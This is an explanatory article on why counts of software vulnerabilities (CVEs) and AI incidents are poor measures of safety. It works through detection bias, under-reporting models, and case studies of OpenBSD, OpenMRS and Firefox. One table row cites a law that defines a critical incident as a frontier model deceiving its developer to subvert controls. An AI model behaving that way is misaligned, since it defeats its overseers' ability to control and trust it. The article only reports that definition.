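# Vulnerability counts and AI incident counts as measures of safety: the effect of detection effort

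## How do vulnerability counts and AI incident counts come into being?

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has found it. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system plays a part in harm, though some databases also include near misses. The standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, which gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier, called a CVE. For AI incidents, researchers mostly use three public collections. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs one of them, the AI Incidents Monitor (AIM). The other two are AIAAIC, whose initials stand for "AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies", and the AI Incident Database (AIID). AIID's editors modelled it partly on the CVE Program (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons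 for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*).

People count the entries in catalogues of vulnerabilities and AI incidents to try to learn whether a product, a company or a whole technology is getting safer. Whether the counts can show this depends on how entries are created. Creating an entry takes many steps, most of them decisions made by people.

### From a flaw to a CVE

Suppose a programmer writes a routine that copies text into a fixed-size block of memory and forgets to check that the text fits. An attacker who sends text that is too long can overwrite the neighbouring memory and perhaps take over the program. This flaw adds one to the product's true number of vulnerabilities, which includes those nobody has noticed. Nobody knows this number for any product of realistic size.

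A software flaw may go unnoticed for years, because someone has to look for it. Detection effort is the people, tools, time and attention that go into looking. A flaw's detection probability is the chance that someone finds it. This depends on detection effort as well as on how difficult the flaw is to spot, so the same mistake is more likely to be found in a popular browser than in an obscure accounting package.

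The reporting probability is the chance that a flaw, once found, becomes public and enters a database. It depends on several separate decisions. A criminal who finds the flaw has a strong incentive to keep it secret. An engineer at the company who finds it before release will fix it, and no CVE will follow.

An outside researcher may instead find the vulnerability and report it to the vendor. The vendor may itself be a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation that the CVE Program allows to assign identifiers. CNAs include many vendors, as well as open-source foundations, national response teams, research groups and firms that run bug bounties. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the CNA whose remit best fits the product a "right of first refusal", and that CNA is often the vendor. The vendor, which a high count would embarrass, therefore often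 decides first whether there is a vulnerability to count.

A vendor that is a CVE numbering authority can refuse to assign an identifier to a flaw in its own product, but its refusal is not final. If the flaw is already public and the vendor refuses, or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body in the CVE hierarchy must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it decides that it is, it must direct another authority to assign the identifier within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. Flaws that are still secret get weaker protection, because a researcher whose vendor denies that the flaw exists has to go through a formal dispute procedure. If the vendor is not a numbering authority, the request goes to MITRE, the US non-profit organisation that acts as the Program's secretariat. MITRE prefers to hear from the vendor but will take a request from the finder if the vendor is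 unwilling or cannot be reached. Whether a flaw enters the catalogue can therefore depend on whether the researcher persists.

Vendors can also repair a flaw without disclosing it. The rules forbid a numbering authority from assigning an identifier to a flaw that nobody has disclosed or intends to disclose. They recommend, but do not require, disclosure when the flaw could cause significant harm or when someone other than the vendor has to act on it. A company that runs the software only on its own servers can often make the repair without its customers having to do anything.

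Other rules raise the count. If an authority still cannot decide after an honest effort whether something is a vulnerability, it should lean towards assigning an identifier. The CVE Program also allows a new entry for unchanged code when faster computers have made a once-sound encryption method unsafe. The definition of a vulnerability changes too, as in the August 2026 revision, which added guidance on when an insecure default setting is a vulnerability. Such revisions never apply to existing entries, so entries from neighbouring years can follow slightly different rules.

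Authorities may also change published entries. They may reject a CVE because no vulnerability turned out to exist, merge several into one, or split one into several. The remaining CVEs are also listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains and from which many studies take their figures. NIST used to aim to add a severity score and a list of affected products to every entry. In April 2026, when submissions were arriving faster than its staff could process them, NIST (2026) restricted this work to entries that meet certain priority criteria. The other entries are still listed, so the total count is unaffected, but a count of "severe vulnerabilities in product X" that relies on NIST's annotations now misses entries that NIST has not annotated.

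### From a harmful event to an incident entry

A fraudster might clone a young man's voice from online videos and phone his grandmother, who wires her savings to get him out of trouble. This adds one to the true number of AI incidents. To detect it, the grandmother must realise that she was cheated, and then someone must work out that the voice was synthetic. If the family thinks a skilled human impersonator made the call, the case is recorded as ordinary fraud.

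Many harms go uncounted because no one notices them. Some have no single moment at which a victim could notice them. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, give the slow loss of critical thinking as an example, and note that harms which accumulate over months or years rarely appear in databases built around single events. Automated monitoring inside companies helps but has limits. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. Those incidents were operational failures, mostly different from harms such as fraud against individuals, but they occurred where one would expect automated monitoring to work best.

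Once the family knows, somebody has to tell the police or a newspaper, and an editor has to think the story worth printing. The grandmother's case is likely to be reported. Li and colleagues suspect that the databases over-represent sensational and easily understood events, such as deepfake impersonation. They expect the databases to under-represent people's secret use of AI at work or in their studies, and problems that companies find while designing and testing their own products, which companies have little incentive or obligation to publish.

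The three databases process published news stories differently. AIID and AIAAIC accept submissions from the public, which people then review, and AIID keeps a leaderboard of submitters to encourage more. AIM automatically monitors news outlets for reports of AI-related harm and groups the stories into entries. Detection effort for AIM therefore depends mostly on the work of journalists and the sensitivity of the software, while for AIID and AIAAIC it also depends on how much time volunteers and editors have.

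An AIID editor who receives the newspaper story applies the checks in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). The story must describe a specific event with an identifiable victim and setting. The harm must be one that probably would not have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. The source must describe real harm or a credible near miss. The event must not already have a record. A story that fails the first or third check may still enter the database as an "issue", which is AIID's term for a hazard that has not yet produced an event. Two years after AIID's public launch, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) described a backlog of issues in the review queue. A story about an event already in the database, or a later lawsuit over it, becomes an additional report under the existing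 incident number, so ten newspaper stories about one fraud should produce ten reports and one incident.

Errors can also inflate the count. AIID records public allegations without judging whether they are true, so an entry may describe something that happened differently, or in which AI played a smaller part than the newspaper reported. A reported count (the number of entries in a database) therefore depends on the true number, the detection probability, the reporting probability and errors in the entries.

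### What qualifies as an AI incident

The databases also use different definitions of what they collect. Sidhu and colleagues compare the main definitions, including two from laws that require companies to report certain events to public authorities.

| Definition | Does unrealised harm count? | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| AIID, "AI incident" | Yes, if harm nearly happened | An allegation is enough; other hazards go under "issues" |
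| AIAAIC, "incident" | Yes | The event must be sudden and must become public |
| OECD (used by AIM), "AI incident" | No; the OECD has a separate term, "hazard" | Covers circumstances and series of events, and indirect harm |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | No | Limited to grave harms such as death, and to breaches of fundamental-rights obligations |
| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | In one case | Includes a frontier model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk |

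AIAAIC's definition of an incident requires the event to become public, so an event that nobody hears about does not count as one. This makes it awkward to ask how many incidents AIAAIC is missing.

The OECD's definition is harder to classify as narrow or broad. Sidhu and colleagues describe it as more delimited than AIID's original one, while Li and colleagues left the OECD's AIM out of their study partly because they judged its definition to be broader. Both readings are defensible. The definition is narrow because it requires harm that has actually occurred, but broad because it includes a "circumstance or series of events", where AIID and AIAAIC look for a single event.

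Atherton and McGregor would also admit some near misses to AIID. If a bank clerk talks the grandmother out of the transfer, they would count the case, provided that a source documents the clerk's intervention. They would also count a robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. They would usually leave out a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard worked, even though the two robots may have moved in exactly the same way. This distinction is sensible, but it means that a developer can lower its count of near misses by improving its safeguards while the underlying malfunction stays as common as before.

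The AI Incident Database (AIID) describes its criteria for admitting incidents as adaptive and refers contributors to a growing set of rules.

### One flaw or three, one incident or thousands

People who agree on what a vulnerability is can still count the same flaws differently. Nguyen and Massacci (2013), in *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models*, give an example from the Firefox 13 browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, published one security advisory about a set of memory errors. Its bug tracker held three reports on the same problem, and the National Vulnerability Database listed three CVEs. A researcher would therefore count one vulnerability using the advisories, but three using either of the other sources.

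Nguyen and Massacci tested formulas that predict how many vulnerabilities will be discovered after a program's release. They found that earlier studies of such formulas had all named their data sources, but none had clearly stated what a vulnerability was or how to count one. They therefore defined five data sets, each with a different rule for what to count. They also objected to treating all versions of a program as one. Each Firefox version could differ from its predecessor in 30% or more of its code, so a rising total for "Firefox" combines flaws from partly different programs.

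Under the CVE Program's rules, flaws get separate identifiers if a programmer could fix each one independently of the others. If the authority assigning identifiers cannot tell whether two problems are independently fixable, it should assign one CVE. If it cannot tell whether two products share the same faulty code, it should assign two.

AI incident counts have no shared unit, not even an arbitrary one. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. Paeth and colleagues ask whether this was one incident or one for each family, and they can't say with confidence when it began or ended. A chatbot with millions of monthly users raises the same difficulty, since even a small rate of false answers can affect thousands of people. AIID's editors have proposed grouping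 such repetitions as "variants" of a known incident. For disinformation campaigns, the current guidelines allow one entry for the whole campaign and others for individual episodes within it, so one fake video can contribute to two entries.

Journalists also influence what counts as one incident. Paeth and colleagues point out that reporters sometimes combine several events into a larger story and leave out the details a database editor would need to separate them. A series of similar car crashes may be counted as one incident or six, depending on how a newspaper reported it. Sidhu and colleagues list how to decide where one incident ends and the next begins among the field's open problems.

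### Why people use the counts anyway

Counts are public and easy to obtain, and they make any two products look comparable. Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, describe the number of vulnerabilities as a widely used outcome measure in academic research, industry and policy. Using public data and automated tools, they could assemble vulnerability counts for about 146,000 packages from npm, the main registry of reusable JavaScript code. They also wanted to measure how quickly each package's maintainers replaced components with known vulnerabilities, which is arguably closer to what users care about. That figure was missing for 85% of the packages, because their components either had no reported vulnerabilities or had ones that nobody had yet patched.

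AI incident data are just as easy to get. AIID offers its whole database as a free download, and Li and colleagues used it, together with AIAAIC, to tabulate the harms in 499 incidents involving generative AI. They warned that their sample probably does not represent the scope or frequency of real harms. AIID's website also shows how many incidents name each company as the developer (who builds the system) or deployer (who puts it to use), so anyone can rank AI companies by incident count in a few minutes. Atherton and McGregor caution that these figures reflect current tagging practice and may change when editors clean up old records, even if no new event has taken place.

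## Why can a safer product have a higher count?

Suppose a company starts to review its code more carefully. Its programmers release fewer new flaws, and its reviewers also find old ones, for which the company publishes CVEs. The product now has fewer vulnerabilities, but its CVE count rises because finding old flaws adds more CVEs than preventing new flaws avoids.

### The count formula

If we leave aside mistaken entries, the count to expect is a product of three quantities:

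expected reported count = true number × detection probability × reporting probability

If a product has 100 flaws, searchers have a 20% chance of finding each one, and half of the flaws they find reach the database, the expected count is 100 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 10. The detection probability (20%) is an average over all the flaws, and the reporting probability (50%) is an average over the flaws found. The same formula applies to AI incidents, with harmful events in place of flaws.

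Statisticians use this formula for diseases and crimes. Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, applied it to tuberculosis in Brazil. The World Health Organization estimated that the country's health system detected between 84% and 91% of cases in 2012 to 2014. They assumed that the true number of cases in a region follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, with mean λ. Each case then enters the records with probability π, which covers both detection and reporting. The recorded count is therefore also Poisson, with mean π × λ.

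The recorded data depend only on the product π × λ. A region that averages 1,000 cases, where the authorities record 10%, produces the same pattern of counts as a region that averages 125 cases, where they record 80%. Collecting more counts would not distinguish the two regions. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) points out that any set of counts is consistent with every case having been reported. People who rank products by their CVE counts make a somewhat weaker assumption, that the same fraction of vulnerabilities is missing for every product.

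To separate the factors, researchers need information from outside the counts. Stoner and colleagues mention two sources, complete records for a subset of places and prior knowledge about the reporting rate, and they used the second. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024) also uses outside estimates of both the true rate and the reporting rate. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a third source in residents' reports to city agencies about problems such as fallen trees. They proved that nobody can separate the incident rate from the reporting rate if the city discards duplicate reports. Duplicates make this possible because the first report shows that the incident exists, and the pace of later reports shows how readily people in that area report. They estimated that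 people in downtown Manhattan report similar incidents at three times the rate of people in Queens. A count of CVEs lacks this information, since a flaw should get one identifier however many people find it.

### Diminishing returns to searching

A simple model describes how detection probability grows with effort. Suppose that every small slice of effort gives searchers the same small chance of finding a particular flaw, no matter how long they have already looked. Write h for how easily they find it, per unit of effort. The chance of missing the flaw throughout is then exp(−h × effort), so

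detection probability = 1 − exp(−h × effort)

This formula comes from the theory of searching for lost ships and similar targets. *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans* (Hong, 2022) traces the theory to work by Koopman in 1946. The formula is still among the most common choices in that field, according to *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023).

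If h is 0.1 per week, ten weeks of searching give a 63% chance of finding the flaw, twenty weeks 86% and thirty weeks 95%. The first ten weeks add 63 percentage points and the last ten add 9, because the searchers, though as effective as before, are more and more likely to have found the flaw already. In real software, returns also diminish because people try the obvious places first. *A model and sensitivity analysis of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) gives this as its reason for using an exponential curve for software defects. It also considers an automated tool that cannot recognise a certain kind of defect. For that defect h is close to zero, so running the tool for longer hardly helps.

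On this curve, doubling the effort multiplies the detection probability by 2 minus its current value. A probability of 10% rises to 19%, which nearly doubles the count, while a probability of 80% rises to 96%, which increases the count by only a fifth. Extra searching therefore raises the count by the largest proportion in products that people have barely examined.

The effort term in the formula is hard to measure. Ozment (2007), in *Vulnerability Discovery & Software Security*, divides effort into the number of searchers, their skill and the hours they work, and knew of no vulnerability database that recorded these accurately. He doubted that the problem would ever be solved, since many searchers are outsiders who don't have to report their hours to anyone. Detection can also improve without any extra hours. A new technique can make a class of flaws easy to find, which Ozment suggests could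 explain some short spikes in the number of vulnerabilities found.

### The reversal condition

Suppose a safety practice removes a share s of the flaws, so that a fraction 1 − s remains, and also raises the detection probability. If reporting stays the same, the count rises when

new detection probability ÷ old detection probability > 1 ÷ (1 − s)

If a product has 100 flaws, searchers find 10% of them, and every flaw found gets an entry, the expected count is 10. The company then adopts code review, which leaves 60 flaws, and searchers now find 25% of them. The expected count rises to 15, while the number of undiscovered flaws falls from 90 to 45. Because code review cut the flaws by 40%, the count rises if the detection rate grows by a factor of more than about 1.67, and here it grew by a factor of 2.5.

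On the exponential curve, raising the detection rate from 10% to 25% takes about 2.7 times the original effort. A 73% increase in effort would have been enough to offset the improvement's effect on the count.

| Share of flaws removed | Growth in detection needed for the count to rise | Detection probability this requires, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | more than 1.11 times | above 11% |
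| 25% | more than 1.33 times | above 13% |
| 40% | more than 1.67 times | above 17% |
| 50% | more than 2 times | above 20% |
| 80% | more than 5 times | above 50% |
| 90% | more than 10 times | impossible |

A count is thus most likely to mislead about practices with modest benefits, and most practices are probably of this kind. A large enough improvement will lower the count even if searchers find a larger share of the flaws. A smaller improvement will also lower it if searchers were already finding most of the flaws, because detection cannot exceed 100%. For example, if searchers find 70 of a product's 100 flaws, a practice that reduces the total to 60 must lower the count to 60 or less.

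Few products are likely to be in that position. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022), a study of packages from npm and its Python equivalent, PyPI, cites an investigation of the medical records system OpenMRS that found 1,047 vulnerabilities using five detection techniques. OpenMRS had 11 CVEs at the time. The investigators may have counted vulnerabilities more generously than a CVE numbering authority would. But even if only one in ten of their findings would have qualified, OpenMRS had about a tenth as many CVEs as qualifying vulnerabilities, and a gap that large could easily let a safer product have the higher count.

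The reporting rate affects the count in the same way as the detection rate, and the two multiply. A company that goes from publishing a quarter of the flaws it finds to publishing half doubles its count, even if its code and its searching stay the same.

The count can also make a practice look more effective than it is. Suppose that 50 of the 100 flaws are easy to find, with a detection probability of 18%, and the other 50 are hard, at 2%. The expected count is again 10. The company's programmers start running an automated checker before release, and it removes 40 of the easy flaws. The expected count falls by 72%, to 2.8, although the true number of flaws has fallen by only 40%.

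These figures are averages, and real counts vary around them. Even if people found each flaw independently, the reviewed product, with an expected count of 15, would have a higher count than the other product, with an expected count of 10, only a little more than four times in five. Discoveries often aren't independent, and when they cluster, counts vary even more. Ozment describes a study of five server programs in which a third of all pairs of successive vulnerabilities were of the same type, perhaps because one discovery prompts people to look for similar mistakes.

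Epidemiologists have a more general version of the reversal condition. VanderWeele and Li (2018), in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, consider studies that record an outcome more accurately in one group of people than in another. When there are no false positives, the true ratio between the groups is the observed ratio divided by the ratio of their detection probabilities. In the code review example, that is 1.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.6, the correct answer. VanderWeele and Li also allow for false positives, and show that measurement error can fully explain an observed ratio above 1 only if the ratio of the groups' detection probabilities or the ratio of their false positive rates is at least as large. Their proof is for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a package has any vulnerability. If reviewed packages are 1.5 times as likely to have a recorded vulnerability, anyone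 who thinks that review has no effect on real vulnerabilities must believe that it raises either the detection probability or the false positive rate by a factor of at least 1.5. Similar reasoning can put bounds on comparisons between AI developers.

### What a regression on a safety practice measures

Researchers usually compare many projects at once, with a regression of vulnerability counts on the practices that each project follows. Logarithms turn the count formula into a sum, which makes it easy to see what such a regression estimates:

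log count = log true number + log detection probability + log reporting probability

The coefficient for a practice is the difference in the log of the expected count between projects with and without it. Even if the two groups are otherwise alike, the coefficient is therefore the sum of the practice's effects on the true number of flaws, on detection and on reporting. In the code review example, these are −0.51, +0.92 and 0, which add up to +0.41, or 1.5 times as many reports. If the company also adopts a disclosure policy that raises the reporting probability from 50% to 80%, the sum rises by another 0.47. The projects with the better practices would then have 2.4 times as many reports despite having 40% fewer flaws.

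This error is an example of detection bias, which distorts a comparison when people search some of the things compared harder than others. A larger sample does not remove it. With thousands of projects, the regression would estimate +0.41 with a very small standard error, but we still could not tell from that whether the coefficient measures flaws or searching.

Missing entries don't bias the coefficient if the same fraction is missing from every project. If searchers found only 5% of the flaws in each project, the terms for detection and reporting would be zero, and the coefficient would equal the effect on the true number. The low detection rate would change only the regression's intercept. So a critic who objects to such a study because of unknown vulnerabilities has to argue that the unknown fraction differs between projects with the practice and projects without it, not just that it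 is large.

Statistical models that correct for under-reporting are of limited help here. In their study of tuberculosis, Stoner and colleagues used unemployment, crowded housing and similar variables to predict the true number of cases, and the promptness of treatment to predict how many of those cases the authorities recorded. They had to choose which variables to use for each prediction, and they show that this choice cannot be made from the data alone. They also assumed that no variable affected both the number of cases and the share recorded. That assumption fails for code review, which both prevents flaws and finds them. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* calls for better data on how practices influence detection as well as prevention.

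### Popularity as a confounder, detection as a pathway

Projects with good practices can have high counts for two quite different reasons, which call for different remedies.

One reason is that popular projects attract security researchers and also have the money and volunteers for code review. In a hypothetical example, there are equal numbers of popular and obscure projects, each with 100 flaws. Researchers find and report 20% of the flaws in the popular projects and 5% in the obscure ones. Four fifths of the popular projects review their code, but only one fifth of the obscure ones do. Even if review neither prevents nor finds any flaws, projects with review will average 17 reports, against 8 for projects without it.

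Popularity is a confounder here because it affects both whether a project uses review and how many reports it receives. The standard remedy is to compare projects of similar popularity. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) lists a common cause as the basic case in which an analyst should adjust. Among the popular projects, those with review and those without it both average 20 reports, so the false association disappears. How well this works depends on how popularity is measured. Researchers tend to use figures such as the number of installations, but Ozment found no evidence that these track the effort of vulnerability searchers, who may prefer software that is in the news or popular among their colleagues.

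The other reason is that the practice itself finds flaws. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* (Núñez and Matthews, 2025) describes the medical equivalent. One study found more diabetes among people who had started taking statins, which lower cholesterol. Patients on a new drug may see their doctors more often and so be tested for diabetes more often, and some of the extra diagnoses may be cases that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The extra testing is a mediator, a step on the causal path from treatment to diagnosis, so the measured effect combines the drug's effect on the disease with its effect on testing.

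Code review can raise a project's CVE count by finding flaws, and neither adjusting for popularity nor running a randomised experiment removes this effect. If a coin toss decided which projects had to review their code, popular projects would no longer be over-represented among those with review. But reviewers would still find flaws, so the projects with review could still end up with more CVEs.

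Adjusting for search effort as well gives the right answer only if review prevents flaws by some means other than searching. In that case, if outsiders search an unreviewed project hard enough to find 25% of its 100 flaws, it has 25 reports against the reviewed project's 15, and the comparison correctly shows a 40% reduction. But much of the benefit of review comes from reviewers who find flaws before release.

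Suppose programmers write more carefully when they know a colleague will review their work, and so introduce 90 flaws instead of 100. The reviewers then find and remove a third of the 90 before release, leaving 60. An analyst who adjusts for effort will compare this project with one with no review policy but the same hours of searching before release. Searching also removes a third of that project's 100 flaws, leaving about 67, so the analyst concludes that review cuts flaws by 10%. This correctly estimates the effect of review beyond the searching it involves, but a manager deciding whether to introduce review wants to know its total effect, which is a 40% reduction.

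Adjusting for a mediator can exaggerate an overall effect or even reverse its sign when the direct and indirect paths work in opposite directions. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) simulated a population in which education raised women's risk of breast cancer directly but lowered it indirectly, because educated women smoked less. Overall, education raised the risk by 2 percentage points, but adjusting for smoking increased the estimate to 13 points. Vulnerability counts also have opposing paths, since preventing flaws lowers the count and finding them raises it. In the original code review example, review raises the count by 50% overall, but lowers it by 40% at a fixed level of detection.

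Adjusting for effort can also make review look better than it is. Some projects attract heavy searching because their code is visibly bad. If an analyst compares projects with equal effort, the ones with review may have reached that level because of the review, and the ones without it because of their bad code. As Cinelli and colleagues explain, adjusting for a variable that the practice affects can create a false association if an unmeasured factor affects both that variable and the outcome.

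### How fixing flaws changes the count over time

Over several years, the count also depends on how many flaws have already been found and fixed. Suppose a product starts with 100 flaws, searchers find 10% of the remaining flaws in the first year and 30% in each of the next two, and the company reports and fixes everything they find.

| Year | Flaws at the start | Share found | Reports | Flaws left |
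|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10% | 10 | 90 |
| 2 | 90 | 30% | 27 | 63 |
| 3 | 63 | 30% | 19 | 44 |

In the second year the count almost triples, although the product is safer than it was. In the third year the search is as thorough as in the second, so the count falls by 30%, the same percentage as the number of flaws. If the searchers then lose interest and find only 5% of the remaining flaws in the fourth year, the count drops to about 2, although the product is hardly any safer. A rival product that also started with 100 flaws, and whose searchers found 10% of the remaining flaws every year, would have 27 reports and 73 remaining flaws after three years. The first product would have 56 reports and 44 remaining flaws, so someone who chose the product with fewer reports would get the less safe one.

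With constant effort, this process gives a curve of total discoveries that rises steeply at first and then levels off. Researchers have had mixed results fitting such curves to real data. Ozment reports that Eric Rescorla could fit an exponential curve to the vulnerabilities of one operating system but not to those of three others. Nguyen and Massacci tested eight formulas on 30 major browser releases and found that a straight line worked best for the first year after release. An S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, steepens and then flattens, worked best for the second and third years. The originators of that curve attribute the slow start to the time searchers need to learn a new product. They give several reasons for the flattening, including that the easy flaws have gone and that searchers have lost interest. Only the first of these two reasons means that the product has become safer,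 and the curve looks the same in both cases.

The example in the table assumes that nobody adds new flaws, which is unrealistic for software still in development. If programmers instead add 10 flaws a year and searchers find 10% a year, a product with 100 flaws stays at 100, with 10 found and 10 added. When searchers begin to find 30%, the yearly count jumps to 30, then declines through 24 and 20 back towards 10, while the number of flaws in the product settles at about 33. In the long run the yearly count equals the number of new flaws, however hard people search. A steady count can therefore be evidence of how many mistakes the programmers are making, but not of how many flaws the product contains.

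Repairs can add flaws too, and Ozment mentions an older model that assumes they do so at a fixed rate. If every five repairs introduce one new flaw, the three yearly counts in the table become 10, 28 and 21, and 53 flaws remain at the end instead of 44.

The other assumption is that the company fixes every flaw that searchers find. If it fixes none of them, the yearly counts are still 10, 27 and 19, because finding a known flaw again doesn't add an entry to the database. But the product still has all 100 flaws, and 56 of them are now public.

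## What happened to vulnerability counts when the search for them intensified?

The people who maintain vulnerability catalogues were among the first to warn against using them to rank products. In January 2006, as the press prepared to publish the previous year's totals, the editor of the CVE list sent several security mailing lists an *Open Letter on the Interpretation of "Vulnerability Statistics"* (Christey, 2006), which asked readers to treat such figures as suggestive at best. Christey pointed out that people had thought only Microsoft's Internet Explorer had a problem with browser vulnerabilities until researchers started to examine other browsers. He also argued that a vendor that publishes an advisory for even the most trivial flaw would have a higher count than one that hires an auditor and quietly patches everything the auditor finds. Counts also depended on the catalogue. After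 a few hours' work, Christey estimated that the rival Open Sourced Vulnerability Database would hold about 50% more records than CVE for the same underlying vulnerabilities.

Two months later, Christey (2006), in *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity*, proposed asking how extensively people have audited a product, who they were, and how complex the flaws they still find are, rather than how many flaws it has had. The mail server Sendmail had a notorious history of flaws, but its recent ones were complex and hard to spot, which suggests that earlier searchers had already found the obvious ones.

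In his open letter, Christey thought reliable, comparable statistics might be a year or two away, but seven years later he was less hopeful. In *Buying Into the Bias*, Christey and Martin (2013) sorted the problems with vulnerability statistics into four kinds of bias. Selection bias arises because researchers choose which software to examine and which kinds of flaw to look for, and because database staff can monitor only some of the places where people announce flaws. Publication bias arises because researchers, vendors and databases each decide what to make public. Abstraction bias comes from differences in counting rules, as in the earlier Firefox 13 example. Measurement bias covers mistakes about whether a flaw is real and how severe it is. They noted, for example, that databases often give a vague report the worst possible severity score.

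A few people can shift the statistics. In August 2008 one researcher, using a crude but effective method, caused a spike in reports of symlink flaws (which let an attacker redirect a program to the wrong file) that stood out against ten years of data. From 2012 two researchers sharply raised a single product's count by concentrating on it. Counts can also fall when a researcher stops publishing. A prominent finder of flaws in industrial control systems did so because keeping them private gave his new business an advantage. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) also concluded from a decade of data that factors outside the software affect the rate of discovery much more than the software's quality does.

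### The falling count in OpenBSD

A falling count is just as hard to interpret. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla argued that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods, which would mean that finding and fixing flaws barely reduced the number remaining. Ozment and Schechter answered him in 2006 in *Milk or Wine*, a study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long made security a priority. They traced 140 vulnerabilities back to the versions that introduced them. Of these, 87 were already in the code when the seven-and-a-half-year study period began in May 1998, and Ozment and Schechter focused on this group so that newly introduced flaws would not obscure the trend. Searchers reported 58 of the old flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. A statistical model fitted to the intervals between reports suggested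 that, by the end of the period, searchers had found about 68% of the flaws present at the start.

Ozment and Schechter read the decline as evidence that OpenBSD was becoming more secure, but they acknowledged that they had no record of the searchers' effort. The estimate of how many old flaws remained depends heavily on that effort. On the simple search curve from the previous section, 58 discoveries followed by 28 imply that about 26 remained if effort was constant. If searchers put in 30% less effort in the second half, about 80 remained. If they put in half as much, more than a thousand remained, and almost the whole decline came from people searching less.

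Other gaps in the data could make OpenBSD look less improved than it was. Its developers had carried out a large audit before the study period and repaired many vulnerabilities without reporting them. They later added safeguards, such as randomised memory allocation, that make a flaw less harmful but leave it in the count. The version with the highest density of reported flaws in its new code, 33 per million lines, introduced new security features. Ozment and Schechter suspected that those features had attracted extra attention from vulnerability hunters.

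The 2006 paper reported that the decline was statistically significant, using tests that assume discoveries are independent. When Ozment reworked the data for his 2007 dissertation, he found that some discoveries were not independent, and he concluded that the decline was not statistically significant.

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox. They collected 263 vulnerabilities for OpenBSD, 136 of them without a CVE, and 1,630 for Firefox. They concluded that both programs were becoming more secure, and that Firefox had almost ten times as many vulnerabilities per line of code. They acknowledged that Firefox is more widely used and so is probably searched more, which may have biased the comparison, and that recent versions might contain flaws nobody had found yet. In 2026 Firefox's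 developers learned how many flaws a more thorough search could find.

### One program, four ways of searching

In the studies of OpenBSD, researchers could only guess how hard people had searched. Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, instead varied the search themselves, applying four techniques to OpenMRS, the medical records system from the previous section. In scripted testing, people wrote test cases based on an industry security standard and carried them out step by step. In exploratory testing, students on a security course each spent three hours attacking the program however they liked. For the third technique, two automated tools sent malformed requests to the running program, and for the fourth, two others scanned its source code for suspicious patterns.

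| Technique | Vulnerabilities found | More severe ones | Found by no other technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted manual testing | 37 | 32 | 11 |
| Exploratory manual testing | 185 | 165 | 157 |
| Automated attacks on the running program | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Automated scanning of source code | 823 | 142 | 822 |
| All four, without duplicates | 1,033 | 329 | 1,003 |

A team that used only automated attacks would have found 23 vulnerabilities, while a team that used only source code scanners would have found 823 in the same program. Only about 3% of the vulnerabilities were found by more than one technique, so the program very likely has more than the 1,033 that were found. Source code scanning found the most vulnerabilities overall, but students exploring by hand found more of the severe ones.

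Counting rules inflate the largest figure, 1,033. The source code scanners listed 233 places where the program lacked protection against forged requests, which make a logged-in user's browser do something the user did not intend. The automated attack tools recorded the same general weakness as one vulnerability. The OpenMRS team also regarded some findings as unimportant, such as error messages that reveal details of source code that is already public. Many of the 1,033 would therefore never have received a CVE. But even the 329 that Elder and colleagues classed as more severe are about 30 times the program's 11 CVEs.

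### Firefox in the spring of 2026

In early 2026 the search for flaws in Firefox intensified abruptly while most of the browser's code stayed the same, which comes close to a natural experiment.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how Mozilla intensified its search for vulnerabilities in Firefox. Mozilla had tried using language models for this in earlier years, but they raised too many false alarms. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic sent Mozilla a first batch of flaws it had found in Firefox. Mozilla's engineers fixed these and then built their own system, in which a model looks for flaws in one file at a time and writes and runs test cases to test each suspected flaw. The system can discard those it cannot reproduce. The engineers ran many such searches in parallel, first with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and later with the more capable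 Claude Mythos Preview.

Mozilla shipped 20 to 30 security fixes a month throughout 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. If these counts measured quality, Firefox would have become at least 14 times worse within a few months.

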